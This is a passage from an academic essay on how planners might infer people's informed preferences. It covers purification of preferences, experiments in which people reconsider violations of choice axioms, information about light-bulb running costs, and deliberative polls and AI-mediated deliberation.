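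Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because cheaper is better on any view. Mugs and snacks have no such objective ranking. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for the following week, and found that those who chose in the late afternoon, when people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often. Even if the time of day seems a poor reason to prefer a Mars bar for next week, it doesn't follow that an apple is the right choice.

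Daniel Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions whether this criticism succeeds. In his version of the cafeteria example, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argues that we can conclude that Joe would prefer fruit, without supposing that an inner agent weighs everything up.

In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply by adding to the story that Joe also thinks small pleasures matter and that a person can be too much of a slave to resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having to eat fruit if he found he had brought too little money for cake. Asking him which Joe is his true self may not help, since his answer could also depend on where he is when asked. Hausman's original case is still convincing as he tells it, because all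 the evidence in it supports the same conclusion. But a planner would need a lot of evidence before treating a real customer like Hausman's Joe.

Another defence of purification considers only whether a person's attitudes fit together, which philosophers call *structural rationality*, and not how her preferences arise. Her purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes were coherent and otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This definition doesn't require an inner agent. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and intends to take the cake, the planner could make his attitudes coherent by changing the last intention. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, likewise argues that economists can specify when people have informed preferences without saying what mental process produces them.

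However, several repairs may be equally small. Joe would also become coherent if he gave up his intention to stay healthy. Circular preferences among three desserts raise the same problem. Reversing any one of the preferences removes the circle, but each reversal puts a different dessert at the top, and no pair of desserts is in the same order in all three resulting rankings.

A short proof shows why better data cannot always rescue purification. In some cases, no method can meet all of these demands:

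1. The planner discards a choice only on evidence of faulty information, attention, reasoning or self-control.
2. The planner's ranking never contradicts a choice that she has kept.
3. The ranking covers every pair of options and is the same in every frame.

Suppose Joe shows no such fault with either display, so the planner keeps both choices. Joe chooses whichever of cake and fruit is in front, and would pay extra for it. Ranking either above the other therefore contradicts one of his choices, and calling them equally good contradicts both. Bernheim and Rangel leave the pair unranked. An economist who insists on a complete ranking must discard or overrule one of Joe's choices without evidence that it was faulty. Letting the ranking vary with the frame would respect every choice, but it would not help the planner arrange the counter.

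Hausman and Fumagalli can accept this proof but reply that such cases are uncommon. Fumagalli thinks inconsistency is rarely widespread enough to stop economists from reconstructing informed preferences. This claim is more plausible for simple bets than for unfamiliar goods.

### The knowledge problem

A planner may be unable to learn people's purified preferences, even if they exist. Rizzo and Whitman raise this objection against governments that try to correct people's mistakes. An official needs to know how large an error is, how it varies between people, and what people already do to compensate for it. Suppose half of a cafeteria's customers underestimate the harm from a slice of cake by £1 and the other half judge it correctly. A 50p tax equals the average error, but it corrects only half of the first group's error and makes the second group pay 50p too much.

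Sunstein and Thaler answer that officials often cannot avoid influencing people. A cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter. She cannot give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on how she arranges the food. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should use the arrangement she thinks will make customers best off.

The argument shows that the director needs some basis for her decision, but not that she knows which arrangement is best. Nor does it support taxes or bans, which she could leave out. It is also hard to reconcile with Sunstein and Thaler's aim of making people better off by their own judgement, because they write that if the display matters so much, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". The director would then have to use some other standard, such as health, and defend it as her own.

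### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden thinks economists should stop looking for purified preferences and try to give people more opportunity. On his criterion, as Fumagalli presents it, one policy gives a person more opportunity than another policy if it offers her every option the other offers, plus something else she might conceivably want. More opportunity is better for her even if her preferences are unstable, because she is free to act on whatever preferences she has at the time. Sugden thinks of her as a *responsible agent* who regards her past, present and future choices as her own, whether or not they are consistent.

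This criterion applies even though Joe is inconsistent. Removing the cake reduces his opportunity, and adding a salad increases it. But moving the cake to the back leaves his options unchanged (as long as he can still find it), so the director cannot use the criterion to decide how to arrange her counter.

Fumagalli objects that Sugden's opportunity criterion cannot rank most policies either. A menu of cake and fruit offers more opportunity than a menu of cake alone, but neither can be compared with a menu of soup and salad. Counting options is a poor substitute, because ten nearly identical cakes would then offer more opportunity than a cake and a salad. To judge how different two options are, economists would probably have to ask what people prefer, but Sugden wants to define opportunity without reference to preferences.

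Fumagalli also doubts that more opportunity is always good for people. Someone fighting an addiction may want fewer chances to give in, and in some situations, giving everybody the option of cheating leaves everybody worse off. Sugden regards people who restrict their own future choices as exceptional, but Fumagalli thinks they are common, and he sees no reason to favour the self who acts over the self who plans.

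These objections do not show that preferences do better where people's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also leaves gaps, which can't be filled without further assumptions. Sugden's proposal is most attractive when people can choose for themselves, since a planner can then widen their options and let them choose. It offers little to a doctor whose patient is unconscious, because a longer list of treatments would not help the doctor decide what the patient would have wanted.

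## Asking people to reconsider inconsistent choices

When a person's choices conflict, a planner who can talk to her can also show her the conflict and ask what she wants to do about it. In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage some hypothetical gambles, and Savage's choices broke a principle of his own theory of rational choice. After thinking it over, Savage reversed a preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though Allais didn't think the original choices were a mistake.

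Economists have since turned Savage's second thoughts into an experimental procedure:

1. Collect a person's choices.
2. Look for choices that together break a general principle.
3. Show her the conflict.
4. Let her change the choices, reject the principle, do both, or leave everything as it is.

If a person changes a choice to fit the principle it violated, the original choice looks like a mistake by her own standards. If she understands the conflict and keeps her choices, she may not accept the principle at all. When several equally small changes would make her circular preferences consistent, she picks one, so the planner doesn't have to.

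### Principles of choice under risk

Expected utility theory implies all the principles that these experiments test, which economists call axioms:

- *Transitivity*: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. Someone who takes tea over coffee and coffee over juice should take tea over juice.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if you choose an option from a large menu, you also choose it from a smaller menu that still contains it. Suppose you pick a 20% chance of $10 when you could have had a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $7. If somebody removes the chance of $7, you should still pick the chance of $10.
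- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which you prefer. The common ratio effect violates this axiom. Cutting the chances of both prizes to a fifth mixes each option with the same 80% chance of nothing, yet it makes some people switch from the safer option to the riskier one.
- *Stochastic dominance*: if one gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching some amount, you choose it. A 30% chance of $10 beats a 20% chance of $10.
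- *Branch independence*: if two gambles pay the same amount in some event, changing that shared amount does not change your choice. If both pay £5 when it rains, your choice should be the same when both pay £50 in the rain. Savage's *sure-thing principle* expresses the same idea.
- *Reduction of compound lotteries*: only the final chances matter, not the stages. Winning £100 if two coins both land heads is as good as a 25% chance of £100.

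### Do people correct themselves?

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. Each payoff was the amount a student could spend every year from age 65. In the scenario, students chose between a safe and a risky investment at 35, and those who took the risk chose again at 50. The researchers presented the same plans in several ways, such as a two-stage gamble and a single list of final outcomes and their chances. They then showed students pairs of conflicting answers side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. Students could change one answer, both or neither. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them repeated the whole procedure.

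Among those who returned, conflicts between presentations fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible number, and circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Violations of one principle did not fall. Under this principle, a choice at 50 should not depend on whether the student is also planning the earlier decision, in which she can turn down the safe investment. Students violated it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end, so some of them may really care about what they gave up.

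The effect on risk aversion is harder to interpret. Students who revised their answers tended to move towards the riskier option. But when Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model that separates attitudes to risk from random error, they found no systematic change in average risk aversion, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. Both findings can be true if most students preferred the riskier options all along. Suppose 100 people all prefer the riskier plan, but 30 pick the safe one by mistake. If reconsidering cuts the mistakes to 10, the share choosing the riskier plan rises from 70% to 90%, although nobody's attitude to risk has changed. An adviser who relied on the first answers might have recommended safer investments than the students wanted. This explanation depends on the model being right, and older people might revise differently.

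In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about the principles first. They presented each axiom to 110 participants as a rule that could make a later choice for them, with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. Participants could let the rule choose or choose themselves. To check whether people would accept any rule they were offered, the experiment also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that gives you C over A if you chose A over B and B over C. Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%.

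Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. In the next gambles, participants broke the axioms they had accepted 30% of the time and the ones they had not accepted 24% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed them each case in which their choices broke a rule they had accepted. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of 468 violations, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. With the opposite rules, they changed their choices in only 20% of 124 violations and dropped the rule in 35%.

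These totals hide large differences between axioms. ("Consistency" here means choosing the same way when the same choice comes up again.)

| Axiom | Violations where people changed their choices to fit the axiom | Violations where they changed their choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
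| Branch independence | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Stochastic dominance | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed these data so that people who broke a rule many times counted no more than people who broke it once. Overall, people still revised more often to fit the axioms than to fit their opposites. When each axiom was tested separately, however, the difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and the irrelevance of alternatives.

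For consistency, the problem may just be too little data, because participants violated its opposite only seven times. The evidence on independence is more telling, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested that axiom in an online experiment with 500 people. Those participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. 78% of participants accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both, which suggests that many had not understood the rules. Participants who accepted the axiom and broke it changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. People were therefore still more likely to revise their choices to fit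 the axiom than to fit its opposite, but even for this axiom, they left most violations unchanged.

### Deliberate violations

Someone who rejects an axiom, breaks it and would happily break it again was invisible in Nielsen and Rehbeck's count of revisions, because they offered a revision only to people who had accepted the rule. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, let all 237 participants in their main experiment reconsider everything, including choices that already fitted the axioms. They left out the opposite rules, and they picked gambles in which a person might have a reason to break an axiom. In this pair, the computer draws a ticket from 1 to 100:

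| Ticket | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, and A gives a 62% chance of at least €9 while B gives only 58%, so A dominates. But a person who chooses A and draws ticket 90 gets nothing, and knows that B would have paid €30. Someone who especially hates missing out on a large prize could choose B even though she understands that A dominates. When Graham Loomes and colleagues offered 90 people this choice with smaller prizes in 1992, 42% took B.

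Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the axiom and making choices consistent with it, and as intentional if the participant ended up not accepting the axiom and still violating it. Testing 237 people on four axioms gave 948 cases, of which 59% involved no violation and 16% were unclear. About 70% of the remaining 240 or so were intentional.

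People also stick with choices that violate a principle after hearing the argument against them. Humphrey and Kruse tested this with the sure-thing principle, in experiments that Bayle et al. and Herweg et al. both discuss. After choosing, participants who had broken the principle read a defence of it, and those who had obeyed it read a defence of breaking it. In one experiment, about a fifth of the participants switched from breaking the principle to obeying it, but about as many switched the other way. Slovic and Tversky found a similar result in 1974, though with only 29 participants and no real money.

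### Why the results diverge

Much of the disagreement comes from whose violations the researchers count. Herweg and colleagues repeated their analysis using only people who had accepted the axiom at the start, and the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. They also ran the experiment with 112 more people, using Nielsen and Rehbeck's plain lists of prizes and chances, which do not show what the other gamble would have paid on the same ticket. These are the percentages of clearly classifiable violations that were intentional:

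| Axiom | Everyone | Only those who first accepted the axiom | Everyone, plain lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% | No violations |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% | 83.3% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% | 71.4% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% | 86.5% |

(Consistency is a more demanding axiom in this experiment. It requires people to treat two gambles alike if they offer the same prizes with the same chances, even when the prizes fall on different tickets.)

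Counting everyone is fairer to people who reject an axiom, but it probably overstates how many do. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it choose for her. If she then breaks it by accident and changes nothing, Herweg and colleagues classify the violation as intentional. In about 71% of their intentional cases, the participant had declined the axiom at the start and never changed her mind. Some of these people had surely thought about the axiom and rejected it, but the data do not show how many. Counting only those who accepted the axiom probably understates how many people reject it.

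The opposite rules may have made the axioms look better by contrast. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, 82% of participants accepted branch independence, but only 40% did in Herweg and colleagues' study, which left out the opposite rules. That study also changed the explanations and called the rules "choice assistants", so the contrast may not account for the whole difference. Benjamin and colleagues make the related criticism that a simple rule can be appealing in the abstract when nothing reminds people why they might want to break it in a particular case.

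Regret is one such reason, but the results for the plain lists in the table give it only limited support. Hiding the ticket-by-ticket comparison did not make people more willing to treat their violations as mistakes. It did eliminate violations of dominance, which 52% of participants had committed at least once in the main experiment. The lists may have stopped people from thinking about regret, or they may just have made the better gamble obvious. Plain lists do not always prevent dominance violations, though. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, which used different gambles, 85% of the participants who accepted dominance violated it at least once.

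Bayle and colleagues suggest complexity as another explanation. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve combining gambles, so people may not recognise a violation even when an experimenter points it out. But they also say that people who violate independence are better understood as rejecting it, which is hard to reconcile with the complexity explanation, since a person who does not understand a rule has not rejected it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who scored below average on a cognitive reflection test changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of violations and dropped the rule in 17%. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. If complexity were the main obstacle, the more reflective people should have corrected their choices more often. The evidence is only a correlation, but it favours rejection over confusion for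 at least some people.

### Pressure and fatigue

A student who sees two of her answers side by side may guess that the experimenter wants them to match. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure this pressure by also asking about pairs that were already consistent. The returning students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs, so the invitation to revise rarely led students to change their answers by itself. However, the consistent pairs gave students no inconsistency to be embarrassed about, so the comparison can't rule out embarrassment as a reason for revising the inconsistent ones. The screens for inconsistent pairs also told students that they had chosen one option "but" had chosen the other elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues now recommend using "and" instead.

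Opposite rules are a better check, because people have no good reason to follow them. Participants who change their choices to fit such a rule are probably deferring to it or confused. In the laboratory, they did so in 20% of violations. Pressure or confusion could therefore explain a substantial part of the 47% who revised to fit the axioms, and all of the online revisions for independence.

Fatigue has the opposite effect, because a tired participant leaves her choices alone and her violations look deliberate. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise a violation of a given axiom and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to the rule. They accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to review,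 and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

### What a revised choice shows

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. They cite Railton, but their procedure meets only part of his specification. The students saw their inconsistencies and had time to think, but they learned nothing new about what it is like to be 80 and living on a fixed income. The procedure can also fail to reveal a false belief that underlies all of a person's choices, because those choices may be consistent with each other.

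Even as a test of reasoning, a revision is ambiguous, because it can correct a mistake or reflect a new preference. Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had changed an answer. In 45.7% of responses, students said their first choice had been a mistake. In another 38.4%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the axiom, but only the first clearly describes a preference that existed before the experiment. The second could equally describe a preference that the experiment helped to create, and different questions might have created another.

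Comparing the two sessions, held a few weeks apart, helps to tell these apart. If students were uncovering settled preferences, their final choices in the two sessions should match. Among those who faced the same sums of money both times, 72.5% of choices matched before reconsideration and 77.7% matched after it. This improvement is much smaller than the fall in inconsistency within each session.

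Benjamin and colleagues looked for a way of presenting choices that produced the answers people always revised towards, and found none. Students did not even tend to move towards the choices they had made in the simpler formats. If people always revised towards the answer they gave in the clearest presentation, a planner could ask every question that way and skip the rest.

Asking people why they refuse to revise inconsistent choices is also informative. In 56.8% of the cases where students kept inconsistent answers, they said that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. This is good evidence against applying the axiom to those students, at least in those situations. In another 24.9%, they said that some of the options were equally good. When students whose choices formed a cycle declined to rank the options, the most common reason, at 45.6%, was that they did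 not know which they preferred. A financial adviser who insisted on a ranking would probably get one, but should not expect it to stay the same.

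## Giving people information and time to deliberate

The students in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment saw where their answers conflicted, but they received no new information about retirement. A planner can get closer to ideal conditions by giving people facts, or time to discuss a question with others, and then asking them again. These conditions will still fall far short of Harsanyi's or Railton's, but the planner can observe people's answers instead of guessing them.

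### Correcting the price of a light bulb

Many governments have banned traditional incandescent light bulbs, partly because shoppers seem to ignore running costs. A compact fluorescent bulb uses a quarter of the electricity and lasts about eight times as long. It also takes longer to warm up and contains mercury, so people who avoid it may not know about the savings or may just dislike it.

*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) reports an online experiment with 1,533 Americans. Each person had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices. Most did this before and after reading two screens of information. The treatment group learned that eight years of light costs $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, including electricity. The control group read about topics such as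 trends in bulb sales. The experimenters then picked one of each person's choices at random and carried it out.

Suppose a shopper who understood the running costs would pay v dollars more for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescents. Before she understands them, she is willing to pay v − b more, where b is her error. If the information removes the error and does nothing else, this amount rises by b. On average, participants were at first willing to pay $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb, and the information raised this by $2.30. When the two packages cost the same, the information raised the share choosing the fluorescent bulb by 12 percentage points, to about 77%.

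Allcott and Taubinsky used these errors to evaluate policies for shoppers who stay uninformed. A $1 subsidy would persuade people who think the fluorescent bulb is worth about 50 cents less than the incandescents to switch. Information raised such people's valuations by $2.11, so by their own informed standards they gain $1.61 from switching. A ban would also affect people who think the fluorescent bulb is worth about $15 less (based on their answers to a hypothetical question). Correcting their error adds only $1.77 to their valuations, so each would lose more than $13. They make about 4% of purchases, but their losses outweigh everyone else's gains. The best subsidy is about $3, while a ban lowers welfare by an average of 44 cents per package sold.

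These conclusions depend on three assumptions about the information:

- *It is neutral.* Participants might have bought fluorescent bulbs to please the experimenters. To check, Allcott and Taubinsky also told some of the treatment group about the mercury and the slow warm-up. The effect was about 7% smaller for them, a difference that could be due to chance.
- *People understand it.* Only 64% answered a quiz question about the savings correctly at first, and 11% still had it wrong after the experimenters told them the answer. In a later survey, about 30% of the treatment group gave roughly the right figure for the electricity savings, and the information had a 34% larger effect on them. If everyone's error was larger by that proportion, the loss from a ban falls to 22 cents.
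- *It is complete.* Even after reading the information, surprisingly many people valued the two packages almost equally, which is odd if they fully appreciated a saving of $40. They may have expected to break or throw away the bulb early, which would be a good reason. But they may also have undervalued savings that arrive a few cents at a time. In a rough calculation that treats this as a further error, a ban raises welfare by $1.22 per package.

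The third assumption is the hardest to test, and it can reverse the verdict on the ban.

Allcott and Taubinsky also went to four large shops and gave a random half of 1,087 customers personalized energy cost figures. Among those who bought a suitable bulb, the information raised the share choosing fluorescents by only 0.4 percentage points, and an effect above 6 points is unlikely. An extra 20% discount raised the share by about 10 points, so some customers were willing to switch. The information may have had little effect because customers already knew the running costs, which such shops display. Their ordinary purchases would then be good evidence of their informed preferences. But customers may instead have forgotten the figures among hundreds of products, in which case their purchases would not be good evidence.

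### How a deliberative poll works

Running costs are a single, fairly simple fact. Questions about immigration or housing involve many disputed facts, and people may want to hear from others whom a policy would affect. In the late 1980s, the political scientist James Fishkin began developing the *deliberative poll* to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the procedure:

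1. Organizers recruit a random, representative sample and ask for their views on a set of proposals.
2. They give participants briefing materials that others have vetted for accuracy and balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. They answer the original questionnaire again.

In many of these polls, a control group answers both questionnaires without deliberating. If its answers change too, the organizers can attribute that much of the deliberators' change to the news or to answering the same questions twice.

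In 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. The control group showed no such shift, according to Wikipedia's article *America in One Room*. In June 2025, 175 Pennsylvania voters deliberated for a long weekend in Philadelphia, with a control group of 502. The figures below come from Bzdek and from *America in One Room* (Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025), a summary of the Pennsylvania results by the Stanford group that runs these polls.

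| Proposal | Event | Who | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home | 2019 | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| A government bond for every newborn | 2019 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| A state bond for every newborn | 2025 | Democrats | 57% | 50% |
| Defend Taiwan if China invades | 2025 | Everyone | 35% | 69% |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 2025 | Everyone | 25% | 50% |
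| Free tuition at public universities | 2025 | Everyone | 60% | 46% |
| Cap tuition at public universities | 2025 | Everyone | 81% | 77% |

The Pennsylvania summary omits how the control group's answers changed, so readers cannot tell how much of each shift was due to the weekend. Chance is unlikely to explain the doubling of support for defending Taiwan, but it could easily explain a four-point change among 175 people.

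Deliberation can widen disagreement. After deliberation, support for more low-skilled visas rose from 41% to 69% among Democrats and from 9% to 29% among Republicans. Both parties moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew from 32 points to 40. On grants to help rural hospitals hire staff, Republican support fell from 83% to 72% while Democratic support rose from 89% to 97%. People with different values can disagree more after learning the same facts, so a planner should not judge whether deliberation has worked by whether it produces agreement.

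Two reports from the Deliberative Democracy Lab describe recent polls about AI. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. The following month, 503 people in the United States and India met online to discuss AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to approve each action. A standard for-or-against poll would have missed that condition.

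A voter who supports defending Taiwan may be well informed without aiming at her own good, like the person in Hersch's example who knowingly drinks poisoned water. Her considered answer is weak evidence about her well-being, though it may be a good guide to policy.

### Learning or social influence

People in a deliberative poll read, listen to experts and talk to strangers within the same few days, so it is hard to tell which of these changed their opinions. A Democrat who turns against giving bonds to newborns may have learned what the policy costs, or may have wanted to get along with the rest of the discussion group. Only learning about the cost is a reason to regard the new opinion as better informed.

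Hewitt and colleagues provide some evidence about deliberation without a group. They assigned 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six AI models. Most participants discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls for about ten minutes, and the rest discussed travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed them with a model, but there was no such pattern among people who discussed travel. Since nobody else was present, pressure from other participants cannot explain the similarity. Information and arguments are the most likely explanation, although a chatbot can also persuade people by means other than good reasons.

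The conversations with AI did not reproduce every effect of the polls. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the conversations. Meeting political opponents may therefore have its own effect, perhaps by making people conform or by teaching them something a chatbot does not, such as how a policy affects someone unlike them. But the polls also lasted much longer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of talking with other people. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that changes of opinion after deliberation are associated with the uptake of well-reasoned arguments. This also supports learning as the explanation for those changes, though it is only a correlation.

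There is less evidence on whether the changes last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed up the 2019 participants about a year later and found that they voted differently from the control group. The paper attributes this to greater engagement with politics, which could persist even if the changes in people's opinions on particular proposals did not. If those changes do fade, that alone would not show that the original opinions were better. People might have shaken off the group's influence, or they might have forgotten what they learned.

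### AI mediators

Deliberative polls are expensive, and few people can attend. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a cheaper procedure with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

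Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system selects statements that should do well in a vote, and the members rank them. They then criticize the winner in writing, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes.

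Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and a financial incentive but were not professionals. Participants' own positions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This score rose by about 8 points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Positions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority, although participants who saw more statements that leaned towards the majority were no more likely to move that way.

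The procedure improves discussion more than information. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. No experts testified, and the system does not check facts. If all five members of a group share a false belief about prisons, the system may summarize their views well but repeat the error.

Later work has questioned whether deliberation should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. A related criticism is that endorsing a statement is not enough, because participants also need to be able to trace and contest how the system has represented them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) presents the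 mediator as one part of a larger process that needs other parts to gather opinions and manage live discussion.

Other experiments with AI assistance have found small effects or none:

- In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to allocate money to charity. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and people felt about equally well heard.
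- In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected with an AI before a group discussion. Their opinions moved by 0.73 points in total, compared with 0.79 in the control group, and the direction of change did not differ. This is reassuring evidence that the AI did not steer them, but it also gives no sign that reflecting with it led them to different conclusions.

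*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets AI agents deliberate in place of their users. This saves users time, but they do not do the learning themselves. If an agent changes its position, the planner has to trust that its user would have done the same after deliberating.

### Choices for an organizer

Whoever writes the briefing decides which considerations people will weigh. In Pennsylvania, Democratic support for limiting rent increases fell from 74% to 57% after participants compared tenant protection with the effect on housing supply. If the briefing and the experts had left out supply, support might have fallen much less. Companies including Meta and Microsoft took part in the 2025 forum on AI agents, and academics and nonprofits vetted the materials for balance and accuracy. Reviewers are good at catching slanted claims, but they can easily overlook an argument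 that nobody has made. A stronger safeguard is to have two teams write briefings independently and give each briefing to a random half of the participants. If the halves reach different conclusions, the organizer knows the briefing matters and can look for the reason.

It is also hard to decide how long a deliberation should last. A few minutes may not be enough for people to absorb the facts, as the quiz about light bulbs showed. A long weekend excludes many people with small children or weekend jobs, even if the organizers pay participants, as Spotlight PA (2025) says they did in Pennsylvania. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An organizer can adjust for age or party, or estimate statistically what absent people would think if informed, but those who stay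 away may differ in ways nobody has measured. Deliberation can also delay decisions. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation that produced a widely praised system for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, but took 20 years.

People who deliberate alone avoid pressure from a group but may never hear the best objection to their view. The Program for Public Consultation partly solves this with surveys that include a briefing and arguments on both sides, but respondents can't ask follow-up questions. Of the Pennsylvania participants, who deliberated in groups, 93% said they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. Confident speakers can dominate a group, though 80% of the Pennsylvania participants thought members of their group had participated relatively equally. An organizer who can afford it could give everyone the same materials and randomly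 assign only some people to discussion groups. Comparing their final answers with those of the people who weren't assigned to a group would show what discussion adds.

### When to stop

Deliberations usually end when the organizers planned, and more time might have changed the results. The Habermas Machine experiments stopped after one round of criticism. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in about two-thirds of cases, so another round might have improved it again. Similarly, if a weekend of deliberation can move support in a poll by 30 points, a month might move it further or move it back.

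If deliberation ends once repeated measurements of opinion show only small changes, it may stop too early, because small changes can add up. Suppose support for a policy starts at 60%, then falls by 12 points on the first day of deliberation and by 6 on the second. If each day's fall is half the previous one, support will level off at 36%. If the fall on day n is instead 12/n points, support will reach zero on day 83. After three days, support would be 39% in the first case and 38% in the second, a difference too small for a poll of a few hundred people to detect.

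Totals can also stay the same while individuals are still changing their minds. If 20 of 100 participants switch from yes to no on the last day and another 20 switch from no to yes, the total does not change, although 40 people switched. The organizer should therefore report how many individuals are still switching, especially if a planner wants to know each person's idealized preference and not just the majority's view.

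A better test is to see whether new arguments change the result. After the second questionnaire, the organizer could ask advocates of the losing side for the best argument or fact that participants have not yet heard, give it to a random half of the participants, and poll everyone again. Another check is to run separate assemblies with different briefings, moderators and experts, preferably also varying the order of the material. In the British online assembly, all the groups discussed the same nine questions, and there was some evidence that they shifted in a common direction on five of them. This is modest evidence that the results did not depend on who was in each group, although every group used the same AI mediator.

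If opinions change under such a test, the organizer ended deliberation too early. If they don't, the result is more secure, though a new fact or argument could still change it.

A planner can act before people's preferences are settled if no plausible further change would alter the decision. Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that shoppers' errors would have to be about 1.7 times as large as they estimated before a ban on incandescent bulbs raised welfare. Someone who finds errors that large implausible can reject the ban without more research. In Pennsylvania, 77% of participants supported capping tuition after deliberating, so support would have to fall 27 points to remove the majority. But only 56% supported state protections for immigrants whose parents had brought them to the country illegally as children. With 175 participants, the margin of error is about seven points, so the organizers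 could not be sure of a majority for these protections even if no one would change their mind again.

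## Inferring informed preferences from other people's data

Most people never take part in a deliberative poll or read a neutral briefing on light bulbs, and an unconscious patient can't answer questions at all. To estimate what these people would want, a planner has to use data about somebody else. The methods for doing this share an assumption. Among people who are alike in the respects that matter, those whose preferences the planner can observe under good conditions want the same things, in the same proportions, as those whose preferences the planner cannot observe. If X stands for the characteristics on which the planner matches people, then

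P(prefers A | X, observed) = P(prefers A | X, unobserved)

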